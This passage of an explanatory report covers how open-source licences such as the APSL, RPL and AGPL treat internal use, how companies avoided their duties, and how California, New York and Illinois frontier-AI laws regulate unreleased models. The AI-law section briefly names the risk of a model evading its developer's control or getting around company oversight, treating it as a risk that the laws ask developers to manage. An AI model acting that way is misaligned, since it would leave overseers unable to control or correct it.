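Technical Pursuit's *Reciprocal Public License 1.5* (2007) has a similar definition, which was already in its *Reciprocal Public License Version 1.1*. In the preamble to version 1.5, Technical Pursuit complains that companies profited from open-source software without returning their improvements, and summarises the remedy: "Once you start running the software you have to start sharing the software." A company has one month from deployment to publish its source code and announce it somewhere that search engines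 will find. It must also publish any scripts and other components it wrote that an outsider of average skill would need to run its version.

Both licences exempted research, but Technical Pursuit's exemption was much narrower. Its Reciprocal Public License defines research as investigating the licensed software to understand its "nature and limits" and its potential uses. A drug company that tested a modified program to see what it could do would be exempt, but the exemption would end if its chemists then used the program to look for new drugs. Apple did not define research and development, so the same company might have argued that Apple's licence also exempted the search for drugs. Research is one of the main uses of AI models inside their developers, and an exemption worded like Apple's could cover most of that work.

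The Reciprocal Public License was clearer than AGPLv3 about employees. It exempts an individual's private, non-commercial use, but not use as an employee, contractor or agent of an organisation. Dumont (2001), writing for Apple in *APSL 1.2*, confirmed that version 1.2 of Apple's licence made the same distinction. Under both licences, staff use therefore triggered the duty even if nobody outside the organisation ever used the program.

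### The Free Software Foundation's objection

The Free Software Foundation's *The Problems with older versions of the Apple Public Source License (APSL)* rejected Apple's first version as a free-software licence. It named three flaws, any one of which it considered fatal:

- People could not modify the program for their own purposes without publishing the changes.
- They had to notify Apple, which gave one organisation central control.
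- Apple could withdraw the licence after a mere accusation of patent or copyright infringement.

Apple had fixed two of these by version 1.2 in January 2001, but companies still had to publish any modified version that they deployed internally. The Foundation made the same complaint about the Reciprocal Public License, which, in the words Mitchell quotes, "requires publication of any modified version that an organization uses, even privately".

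The Foundation also objected that Apple's licence set conditions for simply running software. It did not want copyright owners to have that power, and believed US law did not generally give it to them. The two companies tried to avoid the limits of copyright by relying on users' acceptance of their terms. Apple's licence treated downloading and using the code as agreement, and Technical Pursuit's lists use among the acts that indicate acceptance. Under AGPLv3, by contrast, nobody has to accept the licence to run a program it covers.

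The OSI saw privacy as a separate matter. Its head, Eric Raymond, called Apple's registration requirement a real but minor privacy problem and noted that the Open Source Definition "was not written to address privacy problems", according to ZDNet's *A matter of privacy*. The OSI had approved version 1.2 of Apple's licence, and it approved the Reciprocal Public License 1.5 in September 2009. So two of the main institutions in the field disagreed over whether a licence could require companies to disclose purely internal changes.

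Compliance was also hard to check. Mitchell remarks that anyone who might enforce GPLv2's file-marking rule on private copies is "highly unlikely to find out" about a violation. A duty to publish internal changes has the same weakness. The Reciprocal Public License's one-month deadline starts with an event inside the company, so outsiders would not normally know when it had passed.

### Apple's change of trigger in 2003

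Apple dropped the internal-use trigger after four years. Prabhakar (2003), in *Apple Public Source License 2.0 submitted for OSI approval*, told the OSI that Apple had revised the licence to resolve community concerns. The revised licence let individuals and companies keep internal modifications private.

Version 2.0 of Apple's licence (Apple, 2003) required source code only from those who "Externally Deploy" modified code. That term covers giving the code to anyone else, and using it "in any way to provide a service" through electronic communication with an outside client. The definition expressly includes delivering content, which Rosen's later wording for the OSL did not mention. A company that used modified Apple code to stream films would have to provide the modified source code, even though viewers received only the output. It could offer the source to those viewers alone or publish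 it for everyone.

Apple's lawyers worked with the Free Software Foundation (FSF) on version 2.0 of the Apple Public Source License. *FSF's Opinion of the Apple Public Source License (APSL) 2.0* accepted it as a free-software licence and compared it to the Affero GPL, because both protect people who use software in new ways "without unduly hindering the users' privacy". The Foundation was therefore willing to accept a trigger based on use, provided the use served someone outside the company.

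### How many projects adopted the AGPL

When the Free Software Foundation released AGPLv3, it argued that programmers who choose the GPL to encourage cooperation may be discouraged if others never release their modifications, according to Linux Magazine's *Free Software Foundation Releases GNU Affero General Public License Version 3*. Few developers adopted the licence at first. *AGPL* (2009), a post by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, gives April 2009 figures from Ohloh, a directory of open-source projects.

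| Licence | Projects on Ohloh, April 2009 |
|---|---|
| GPL | 102,645 |
| GPLv3 | 1,189 |
| AGPL | 110 |
| AGPLv3 | 49 |

The most useful comparison is between the two version 3 licences, which the Foundation published in the same year. GPLv3 had about 24 times as many projects as AGPLv3. But AGPLv3 was less than two years old, so these figures cannot show how common it later became. They also count every project equally, regardless of size, although MongoDB's database alone later made AGPLv3 important to cloud companies.

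Developers could close the ASP loophole by choosing the AGPL, but few had done so. RedMonk took this as evidence that most developers did not see the loophole as a serious threat, although critics had called it "the cancer of open source" and the GPL's "fatal flaw". RedMonk also acknowledged that the AGPL would keep some potential users away.

Google, the critics' main example, shared some of its work although it had no duty to. It had published patches for the MySQL database and contributed 965 changes to the Linux kernel over a series of releases, fewer than IBM, Novell or Red Hat but more than HP. RedMonk admitted it was impossible to say what Google kept back for competitive advantage.

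## How did companies avoid the duties in these licences?

Companies avoided the duties in open-source licences in four ways. Some used the code without triggering the duties. Google, for example, kept its changes to Linux private by running the modified system on its own servers. Others did what the licence literally required but withheld much of the benefit. A third group stopped relying on the licence by refusing the code, paying for different terms or switching to a replacement. The rest broke the licence. Only breaking it was clearly unlawful, although courts have never settled some of the other cases.

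### Staying outside the trigger

The GPL's duty to share changes applied to some competitors and not others. As RedMonk pointed out in 2009, Canonical, Novell, Oracle and Red Hat had to share their changes to Linux, even with one another, because they distributed copies. Amazon, eBay and Google could change the same code, run it on their own servers and share nothing. The software entrepreneur Fabrizio Capobianco wanted to see how Google had altered the Linux file system to run its huge number of servers, but he had no right to the modified code.

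This was lawful under GPLv3 and, as the Free Software Foundation read it, under GPLv2. AGPLv3 ruled it out only for modified programs. A company can run an unmodified AGPLv3 program, write closed software as a separate program, and have the two exchange messages over a network. Suppose the courier company from the earlier examples runs an unmodified AGPLv3 map server. Its own route planner gets distances from the map server and does the rest of the work itself. The company owes its customers no source code for the map server, and it can keep the planner's code secret as long as the two count as separate programs.

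Before MongoDB replaced AGPLv3 with the SSPL, a cloud company could lawfully sell MongoDB's database as a hosted service alongside closed software for creating accounts, monitoring and backups, as long as it did not modify the database and kept the other software separate.

The boundary between one program and another is not always clear. *Reading AGPL* asks whether a company that builds a web service out of smaller services, which call each other over the network, must publish the source code of all of them. It also asks whether the answer changes if each service runs in its own container, a sealed package with its own operating system. The guide answers neither question, and it warns that US courts mostly oversee disputes until the parties settle, so the courts may not answer them either.

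### Complying in form

TiVo sold digital video recorders that ran Linux. It published the source code of its modified version, as GPLv2 required, so anyone could study or change it. But the recorder checked its software for TiVo's digital signature at startup and would not run any that lacked it. Owners therefore could not run a changed version on the recorder they had bought. The Free Software Foundation called this practice "tivoization".

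GPLv3 was partly a response to TiVo. When a company sells a consumer product containing GPLv3 software, section 6 requires it to supply the "Installation Information", including any keys, that an owner needs to install and run a modified version. The rule has limits:

- It does not cover products made only for businesses.
- It does not apply if nobody, including the manufacturer, can install new software on the device.
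- The manufacturer does not have to provide support or a warranty for a modified device, and may cut it off from a network that the changes harm.

The new rule did not apply to Linux, the program at the centre of the dispute. A new licence binds only users of code whose owners adopt it, and Linux's developers kept its kernel, the core of the system, under GPLv2. Manufacturers could therefore keep selling locked devices that ran Linux.

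A California court considered a similar question in December 2025, in a case against the television maker Vizio. According to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026), the judge found that GPLv2 requires companies to share code so that others can use and modify it, but does not require them to let owners reinstall modified code or to make sure that devices still work afterwards. On that reading, TiVo acted lawfully.

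However, the ruling comes from a single trial court, and the plaintiff, the Software Freedom Conservancy, disputes its importance. The Conservancy, a New York non-profit that enforces open-source licences, says it never argued that modified devices must keep working. It still maintains that the manufacturer owes buyers the scripts it used to install the software. GPLv2 lists installation scripts as part of the source code, but a script may be little use to an owner without the manufacturer's key.

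Red Hat, which sells subscriptions to Red Hat Enterprise Linux, limited access to the system's source code by contract. For years it had published the code for anyone to download, and projects such as AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux used it to build free copies. In June 2023 Red Hat began giving the exact source of its releases only to customers and partners. The public could still see the code of CentOS Stream, a version slightly ahead of the commercial product.

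The GPL allowed Red Hat to stop publishing its source code, because a distributor that supplies source code along with its program does not have to give it to the general public. Red Hat's customer agreement is more contentious. Customers may legally pass on GPL-licensed source code, but Red Hat can end a customer's subscription if the customer uses it to redistribute the software. The customer keeps its existing copies but loses future updates.

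Whether this is lawful depends on the GPL's ban on "further restrictions". Red Hat can argue that it leaves the customer's rights intact and merely chooses whom to do business with. Critics reply that a right is restricted if the customer loses its security updates for using it. No court has decided the point.

The change did not stop the copies. Rocky Linux said it would get the source from Red Hat's public container images and from cloud servers that anyone can rent by the hour. AlmaLinux stopped trying to make exact copies and aimed only to run the same applications.

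### Refusing the code or paying for other terms

A company that does not use a program has no duties under its licence. Google's *AGPL Policy* bans the use of AGPL-licensed code at the company. Engineers may not add it to Google's main code repository or use it in any product. They need permission from the office that handles open-source software to install an AGPL program on a work laptop. Google's *Using*, a general guide for staff, still contained the ban in September 2026.

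Google mainly fears that an engineer might accidentally make Search, Gmail, Maps or YouTube depend on AGPL code, which would force it to publish the whole product's source. The policy describes the ban as "aggressively-broad" and says that anything AGPL software links to must carry the same licence. The Build, a blog, says this "maximalist reading" of the licence is not settled. But it notes that nearly all of Google's code sits in one densely connected repository, so even a small chance that the reading is right would worry the company. Case-by-case legal review would also be expensive. Chris DiBona, who ran Google's open-source office, said in 2011 that the ban saved engineering time.

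In *The falsehoods of anti-AGPL propaganda*, the programmer DeVault (2020) asks why Google publishes its internal rule against the AGPL. DeVault suspects that Google wants to discourage other developers from choosing the licence, so that it can use more software without giving anything back. This is speculation, and the legal risk alone would explain the ban. Whatever its motive, Google may lawfully refuse a licence, and it gives up the software when it does.

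Some companies pay for an exception so that they can still use the software. A developer that owns all the copyright in a program can offer it to everyone under the AGPL and also sell companies a separate licence without the duty to share source code. Google's policy says the company may have "alternative licenses" for some AGPL code. *The AGPL license*, a policy of the US home-remodelling company Power HRG, also asks staff not to add AGPL code to the company's repositories. Power HRG grants some exceptions, and staff can ask an internal review team to obtain a commercial licence.

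Companies can lawfully buy an exception from the copyright owner, who often wants to sell one. For such an owner, the duty to publish source code is partly a way to persuade companies to pay. Companies that pay do not release their source code to the public.

### Replacing the program

Amazon offered a similar database without using MongoDB's code. In January 2019, three months after MongoDB adopted the SSPL, Amazon launched DocumentDB, which accepts the same commands as version 3.6 of MongoDB. Amazon said that DocumentDB imitated the responses of a MongoDB server. Customers could therefore move existing applications to DocumentDB with few changes.

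The SSPL did not apply to DocumentDB, because a licence's conditions cover only the code released under it. Amazon probably did not build DocumentDB in response to the SSPL, since a database service takes much longer than three months to develop. But because Amazon had its own service, the new licence did little to constrain it.

When the search company Elastic and the database company Redis adopted stricter licences, competitors avoided the new terms by forking the code, which means they took the last version released under the old licence and developed it themselves. They could do this because the new terms applied only to new versions. The old licences were permissive and let anyone modify and sell the code without sharing their changes.

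| | Elasticsearch | Redis |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier licence | Apache 2.0 | BSD |
| Change of licence | 2021, to a choice of the SSPL or Elastic's own licence | 2024, to a choice of the SSPL or Redis's own licence |
| Fork | OpenSearch, started by Amazon in 2021 | Valkey, started in 2024 with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle |
| AGPLv3 added as a further choice | August 2024 | May 2025 |

The forks were lawful because Elastic and Redis could not withdraw permission they had already given for the older code. They were also expensive, because Amazon had to maintain a large search engine that Elastic had previously maintained for everyone, and Valkey's supporters had to share similar work.

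Elastic and Redis later offered the AGPL alongside their other licences, which made their programs open source again by the Open Source Initiative's definition. By then, the forks, which kept their permissive terms, had their own developers and users. A company with a policy like Google's still couldn't use Redis under the AGPL, but it could use Valkey.

### Breaking the licence in public

In October 2021 Donald Trump's media company announced Truth Social, a social network. People who reached a test version of the site recognised Mastodon, a social-networking program licensed under AGPLv3. Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open-source licences, wrote in *Trump's Truth Social Platform Accused of Violating AGPL* (2021) that the site's terms described its source code as proprietary "unless otherwise indicated", and that the site apparently lacked the required licence notices.

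Mastodon's developers had no access to Truth Social's servers. On 26 October they wrote to its chief legal officer to demand the complete source code. Their letter, which Vice published, relied on "public reports" that the site used Mastodon's code and that users had been able to connect to it, and those two facts were enough to support the demand.

AGPLv3, unlike GPLv2, gives first-time violators a grace period to correct the problem. Kühn (2021), who works for the Software Freedom Conservancy, explained in *Trump's Social Media Platform and the Affero General Public License (of Mastodon)* that the company behind the platform had 30 days to comply or would permanently lose its right to use the software. Meeker thought this grace period explained why nobody had yet gone to court.

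By 9 December, Truth Social had added a page linking to an archive of Mastodon source code, and Mastodon (2021) wrote that this seemed to bring the site into compliance for the time being. No court ruled on the case, but if the site ran a modified version of Mastodon, as Mastodon's developers believed, offering it to users without the source code breached the licence. Outsiders could not confirm that the archive had ended any breach, because they could not compare it with the code on the company's servers.

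A more recent dispute concerns Bambu Lab, which makes 3D printers. Its program for preparing objects to print, Bambu Studio, is based on an older AGPLv3 program called PrusaSlicer. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Comprehensive Response to Bambu's AGPLv3 Violations* (2026) says the organisation confirmed two violations, though these are its own findings and not a court's. The complaint grew out of Bambu Lab's dispute with Paweł Jarczak, an independent developer who had published his own analysis of the company's conduct. Bambu Lab dropped its legal pressure on Jarczak after the accusation, according to Notebookcheck's *Bambu Lab backtracks after SFC accuses company of AGPL violations*.

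Part of a breach can stay hidden even when the program is on customers' own computers. Kühn told All3DP, a website about 3D printing, that more violations were "very likely" to exist "under the hood". Outsiders can examine the executable code, but working out which programs it came from takes skill and time.

### Breaches that outsiders cannot see

Truth Social was easy to catch because Mastodon produces the pages that visitors see. If the company had instead modified an AGPLv3 program that sorted posts on the same servers, visitors might not have noticed, even though the company might still have owed its users the source code.

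A breach involving software that only staff use would leave even less evidence. If a company had run its payroll on modified Apple code and ignored the 1999 licence's duty to publish, Apple would probably have found out only from an employee, documents in an unrelated lawsuit, or a buyer auditing the company's software before a takeover.

The people most likely to know about a breach may have no duty to reveal it. *Reading AGPL* notes that AGPLv3 does not require users to accept an offer of source code or to police violations for a program's developers. A client that privately receives a modified version from a consultant can therefore keep quiet about it, even if the consultant should have offered the code to other users.

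Detecting a violation can take years even when anyone can buy the product. Denver Gingrich, the Software Freedom Conservancy's director of compliance, has said the organisation first received reports about Vizio's televisions in 2012. It bought and examined one in 2018, and sued Vizio in 2021.

### Who can enforce a licence

The copyright holder can sue anyone who breaks a licence's conditions, although in the early years it was uncertain whether courts would enforce them. Courts began to uphold open-source licences in the 2000s, according to the news site FOSS Force. The first US lawsuits over the GPL, in 2007, concerned BusyBox, a set of small programs found in many household devices, and ended in settlements.

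Copyright holders may not enforce these licences because they lack money, have lost interest or want to stay on good terms with large companies. People who bought the product may care more about the source code, but it is unclear whether they can sue. The Software Freedom Conservancy sued Vizio as one of its customers. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), copyright holders brought all the earlier US cases over GPLv2.

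The Conservancy bought Vizio televisions that ran Linux and asked for the source code. Vizio tried and failed six times to supply it, according to PPC Land, an advertising news site. Heise's *TV Software* reports that each version was incomplete or would not compile into a working program. In October 2021 the Conservancy sued in California, asking the court to order Vizio to hand over the code rather than pay money.

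The Conservancy argues that GPLv2 is a contract between Linux's developers and Vizio, and that it is meant to benefit people who buy a television. Contract law sometimes lets such "third-party beneficiaries" enforce an agreement they did not make. The Conservancy also argues that Vizio made a direct promise, because a menu on the television offered the source code and a Conservancy employee accepted the offer through customer support.

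Vizio replied that copyright law displaced the contract claim, which would have meant that only copyright holders could sue. It first moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in 2022. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Current Status of Vizio Case* explains that the judge agreed the claim contained an "extra element" that copyright law does not cover. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reports that the state court reached the same result on 29 December 2023 and let the case continue.

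These rulings did not settle whether buyers can enforce the licences, although Heise reported that they did. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* reported that the judge was inclined to accept the direct-promise argument but to reject the third-party argument, mainly on procedural grounds. In February 2026 she made neither finding final and left both arguments for trial. Baker Botts reports that she considered buyers' rights unsettled and found that the parties still disagreed about who had asked Vizio for the code and when.

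The trial has been postponed repeatedly. It was due to start on 12 January 2026, but the court took it off the calendar four days earlier, about an hour before a preliminary hearing (Kühn, 2026, *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*). The next date was 10 August. On 4 December 2026 the Software Freedom Conservancy still listed the case as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026", and reported no verdict.

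A win for the Conservancy would greatly increase the number of people who could enforce the GPL against makers of televisions, routers and other devices. Users of a web service might try a similar argument under AGPLv3, since section 13 entitles them to an offer of source code. The argument would not work for purely internal use, because nobody outside the company receives a copy or an offer.

### When avoidance worked

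Whether a company could avoid a duty depended on what its customers needed, what substitutes it had and what outsiders could see.

| What the company did | It worked when | It failed or became costly when |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed outside the trigger | Customers wanted a service and did not need a copy of the program | The owner widened the trigger and the company needed new versions |
| Complied in form | The licence required source code but not the means to run a changed version, or customers feared losing a contract | The owner adopted stricter terms, or competitors could get the source elsewhere |
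| Left the licence | The company could do without the program, pay for other terms, write a substitute or fork an older version | No good substitute existed and the owner would not sell an exception |
| Broke the licence | Outsiders could not see which code the company used | The code was recognisable in public and someone with a right to sue took action |

Stricter terms could close a gap in a licence, but they also gave companies more reason to avoid software released under it. Large companies could do this most easily. Amazon had the engineers to build a database and maintain a search engine, whereas a small hosting company might have had to publish its code, pay or close the service.

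The known breaches are not a fair sample, because they all involved something outsiders could examine. Truth Social had a public website, Vizio sold televisions in shops, and Bambu Lab gave its customers a program to install. A company that broke a licence only on its internal systems would be unlikely to be discovered, so there is no way to tell from these cases how common internal breaches were. Lawful avoidance is also hard to measure, since companies that host modified GPL software do not have to say that they have changed it.

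## What do US laws require before a model is released?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. All three require large developers to tell the state about the risks of internal use, whether or not they ever release the model. Large developers must also publish their general approach to these risks, but no state requires them to announce that a particular unreleased model exists. Congress has not passed a comparable law.

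The first such law was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. CalMatters' bill-tracking page, *SB 53* (2025), still listed the September 2025 text as the latest version at the end of November 2026.

New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and then rewrote it to match California's law more closely. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to the Springfield Business Journal. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 only California's is in force.

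### Which developers the laws cover

The three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train such a model, so the laws can apply to it long before it releases anything. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

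The main duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers. Suppose a research company has raised billions of dollars, trains a model above the threshold and uses it only for its own research. Investment is not revenue, so the company would not count as large unless it had an affiliate with enough revenue. The company would have to report critical safety incidents, which are dangerous events listed in the laws, and could not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But it would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state any summary of its internal use.

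The state also could not fine this company under these laws for failing to report an incident, because the main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits start on 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
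| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. The $1 million maximum is small for companies of this size, at about 0.2% of a year's revenue even for a developer that only just counts as large. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million.

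### When a developer "deploys" a model

In all three states, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. This includes letting customers use the model over the internet, even if the weights never leave the developer's servers. The definition therefore has no equivalent of the ASP loophole, and in this respect it resembles "external deployment" in the Open Software License. Use by the developer's own staff is not deployment, however extensive.

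Giving outsiders access to a model also doesn't count as deploying it if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Pre-release testing like METR's three weeks with GPT-5 would not trigger a transparency report. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also exempts access for research on the model. That would cover a university studying how the model works, but probably not a drug company using the model to study proteins.

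This definition would settle part of the argument over when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, because access for a single outside customer is enough, even without an announcement or general sale. But access mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. If the early customers were instead mainly using the model to find flaws in their own software, the transparency report was due when they first got access, not on 7 April. A security team trying a new model on its own code could fit either description.

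None of the three laws defines "third party", so they leave open the question about contractors that GPLv3's drafters had to resolve. A developer might argue that a contractor working under its direction, or another company in the same group, is not a third party. SB 53 defines "affiliate", but uses the term only to add up revenue.

A company could probably avoid the trigger by selling only the model's output, since its customers would never use the model itself. The same is probably true under the Open Software License.

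### What developers have to publish

A developer must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys the model, so the public may first hear of the model on launch day. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results of those assessments, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under their safety framework. A developer can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card.

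The required contents do not include the date when staff began using the model. Anthropic gave that date for Mythos Preview in its system card, but another developer could leave it out and still comply.

Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risk. This duty doesn't depend on releasing a model. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model:

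- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A model can pose a catastrophic risk without leaving the company, because the risk can come from developing, storing or using the model as well as from deploying it.

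SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. Three of them deal directly with models inside the developer:

- Under (a)(4), how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
- Under (a)(7), how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering.
- Under (a)(10), how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight.

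New York and Illinois have the same list. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which leaves less room for general statements of intent.

A framework describes a company's methods and does not have to mention any particular model. A reader might learn that a developer tests every new model before giving it to staff, without learning that staff started using one last week. The developer must follow its own framework, and the state can seek a penalty if it does not. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. But as Delaney and colleagues point out, neither California nor New York sets a minimum standard for the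 framework.

### What "extensively" means

None of the three laws defines when internal use becomes "extensive". Kwon and Casper observe that the word could refer to how long staff have used a model, how much they use it, how closely it connects to other systems or how much the company relies on its output.

These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model is in extensive use. Suppose a developer gives one new model to 20 researchers, who let it run training experiments day and night, and another to 5,000 employees, who use it to tidy up their emails. Only the second model is in extensive use if the measure is the number of users, but only the first may be if the measure is computing power or access to sensitive systems.

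Kwon and Casper call this word the most notable undefined boundary in the state laws and describe it as the threshold that triggers duties on internal use. But it appears only in (a)(4), which concerns the review before a decision. Neither the duty in (a)(10) to explain how the company manages the risks of internal use nor the separate duty to send the state summaries has this threshold. A developer that considers its internal use of a model modest must therefore still include that use in the explanation and the summaries.

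The definition of extensive internal use matters most for timing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reads (a)(4) of SB 53 as requiring the framework to explain, before such use begins, the company's safeguards and why it considers them adequate. The text is looser and requires only a description of how the developer approaches reviewing them. A developer can set its own test for extensive use in the framework, but must then follow it. If the framework adds no detail to the statute's wording, an attorney general would struggle to prove that the company held its review too late.

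### What the state learns in confidence

Subdivision (d) of SB 53's main section requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. California's office does not have to agree to the new schedule, but New York's does, and the Illinois law also refers to the agency's agreement.

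Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal for submitting internal-use summaries and incident reports.

The law specifies little about what a summary must contain. It does not expressly require the developer to name the model, give test results or say how many people use it. Delaney and colleagues wrote their reporting guide to fill this gap. They want developers to cover harmful actions by the model and misuse by employees, and to discuss whether the model or employee has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. Details of the defences against employees would go in a confidential annex, since they could help someone evade those defences. The guide is only a recommendation, and a much thinner summary could satisfy the law.

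A summary can also arrive after the public knows about the model. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. If a developer with those dates sent summaries at the end of March and June, the office could learn about the model a week before the announcement. If it sent them in mid-February and mid-May, the office might learn about it five weeks after the announcement. The summaries are more useful when a model stays internal for a year, because the state would receive several that the public never sees.

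According to the California Assembly analysis, late amendments removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and instead required developers to send confidential summaries to the state. The final law exempts these summaries from public-records requests and limits access to officials who need the information. The legislature said it kept them secret because publication could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

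Officials in other governments may not see internal-use summaries either. SB 53 expressly lets California officials share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. New York's law lets its office share them with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

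The table shows what a large developer must disclose about two models, one that it has released and one that it uses only internally.

| | Released model | Model used only internally |
|---|---|---|
| What the public learns about the model | A transparency report, no later than deployment | Nothing |
| What the public learns about the company's methods | Its framework, with material changes published within 30 days | The same framework |
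| What the state learns regularly | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the model's internal use, every three months or on another schedule | The same summary |
| What the state learns after a critical safety incident | A report within 15 days in California, or 72 hours in New York and Illinois | The same report |
| What happens if an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone | The developer tells an appropriate authority within 24 hours | The same |

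Release therefore changes what the public learns far more than what the state learns. The public may still learn something about incidents in internal use, because California must publish an anonymised report on incidents every year from 2027. New York's annual reports begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029, and both can also include other information that officials consider relevant to frontier model safety.

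### Registration in New York and Illinois

New York also requires large developers to identify themselves. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the state's code on registration, bars a large frontier developer from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a statement with the new office. A large developer therefore has to register even if it only trains a model or runs it for its own staff.

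The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The company must renew it every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes materially out of date. If it fails to file, the office can fine it $1,000 a day. The office also publishes a list of registered companies.

Illinois will require developers to register from 1 January 2027 and to renew their registration yearly. California has no such register and has to identify the covered developers itself. As Kwon and Casper note, registration identifies companies for the state to watch but not the models they run internally. It is still useful because officials need to know which companies might have an unreleased model before they can ask about it.

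New York's law applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. This limit matters more for internal models than for released ones. A popular chatbot will have users in New York, but a developer could train an unreleased model in Texas and let only its California staff use it. The law arguably would not cover that model, even if the company had registered because of a chatbot it had released. That argument would be much weaker if staff in a New York office also used the model.

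### Federal proposals

The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act was introduced on 29 September 2025, the day California's governor signed SB 53. According to Kwon and Casper, the Department of Energy could request a developer's code, training data and model weights, rather than just a summary. Anyone developing an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" would have to cooperate. This arguably includes a company that builds a model only to automate its own research.

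However, the bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and it defines deployment as release or access "outside the custody of the developer". A company that refused to hand over a model's weights could not lawfully sell the model, but the ban would have no effect if only the company's staff used it. Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill has no enforcement mechanism for systems that never leave the developer. The department would also have to know that such a company existed before it could ask for anything, and the bill has no equivalent of New York's register.

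The state laws require less information about internal models, but a large developer that fails to send its summary can face a penalty even if it never releases a model.

In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives released a draft AI bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Congress had not enacted the bill by early December.

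A bar like that could end the states' internal-use summaries, which cover models that developers have not released. Officials would then learn about these models only if the new federal duty also covered internal use.

The White House has also opposed state regulation. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), updated in August, warns that some state AI laws may be challenged or preempted (overridden by federal law) under Executive Order 14365 or the White House's policy framework for AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress would have to override the state law, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

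Despite this opposition, states have continued to copy one another. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, so the three states could set national practice without Congress. That is plausible for frameworks, since a company can publish one document for every state. The reasoning applies less to confidential summaries, which go to separate offices under slightly different rules.

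### Is disclosure enough?

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends the states' approach in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and argues that it holds developers to their safety commitments. This argument is strongest for released models, because outsiders can compare a transparency report with the model. When a model is unreleased, the public can read the framework but can't check it against the model.

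Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, takes the opposite side in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It credits the law with making companies answerable for their own commitments, but calls "mere transparency" insufficient. The two positions are closer than they sound, since SB 53 could be a starting point for stricter rules. They differ more on whether Congress should adopt its approach as the national standard.

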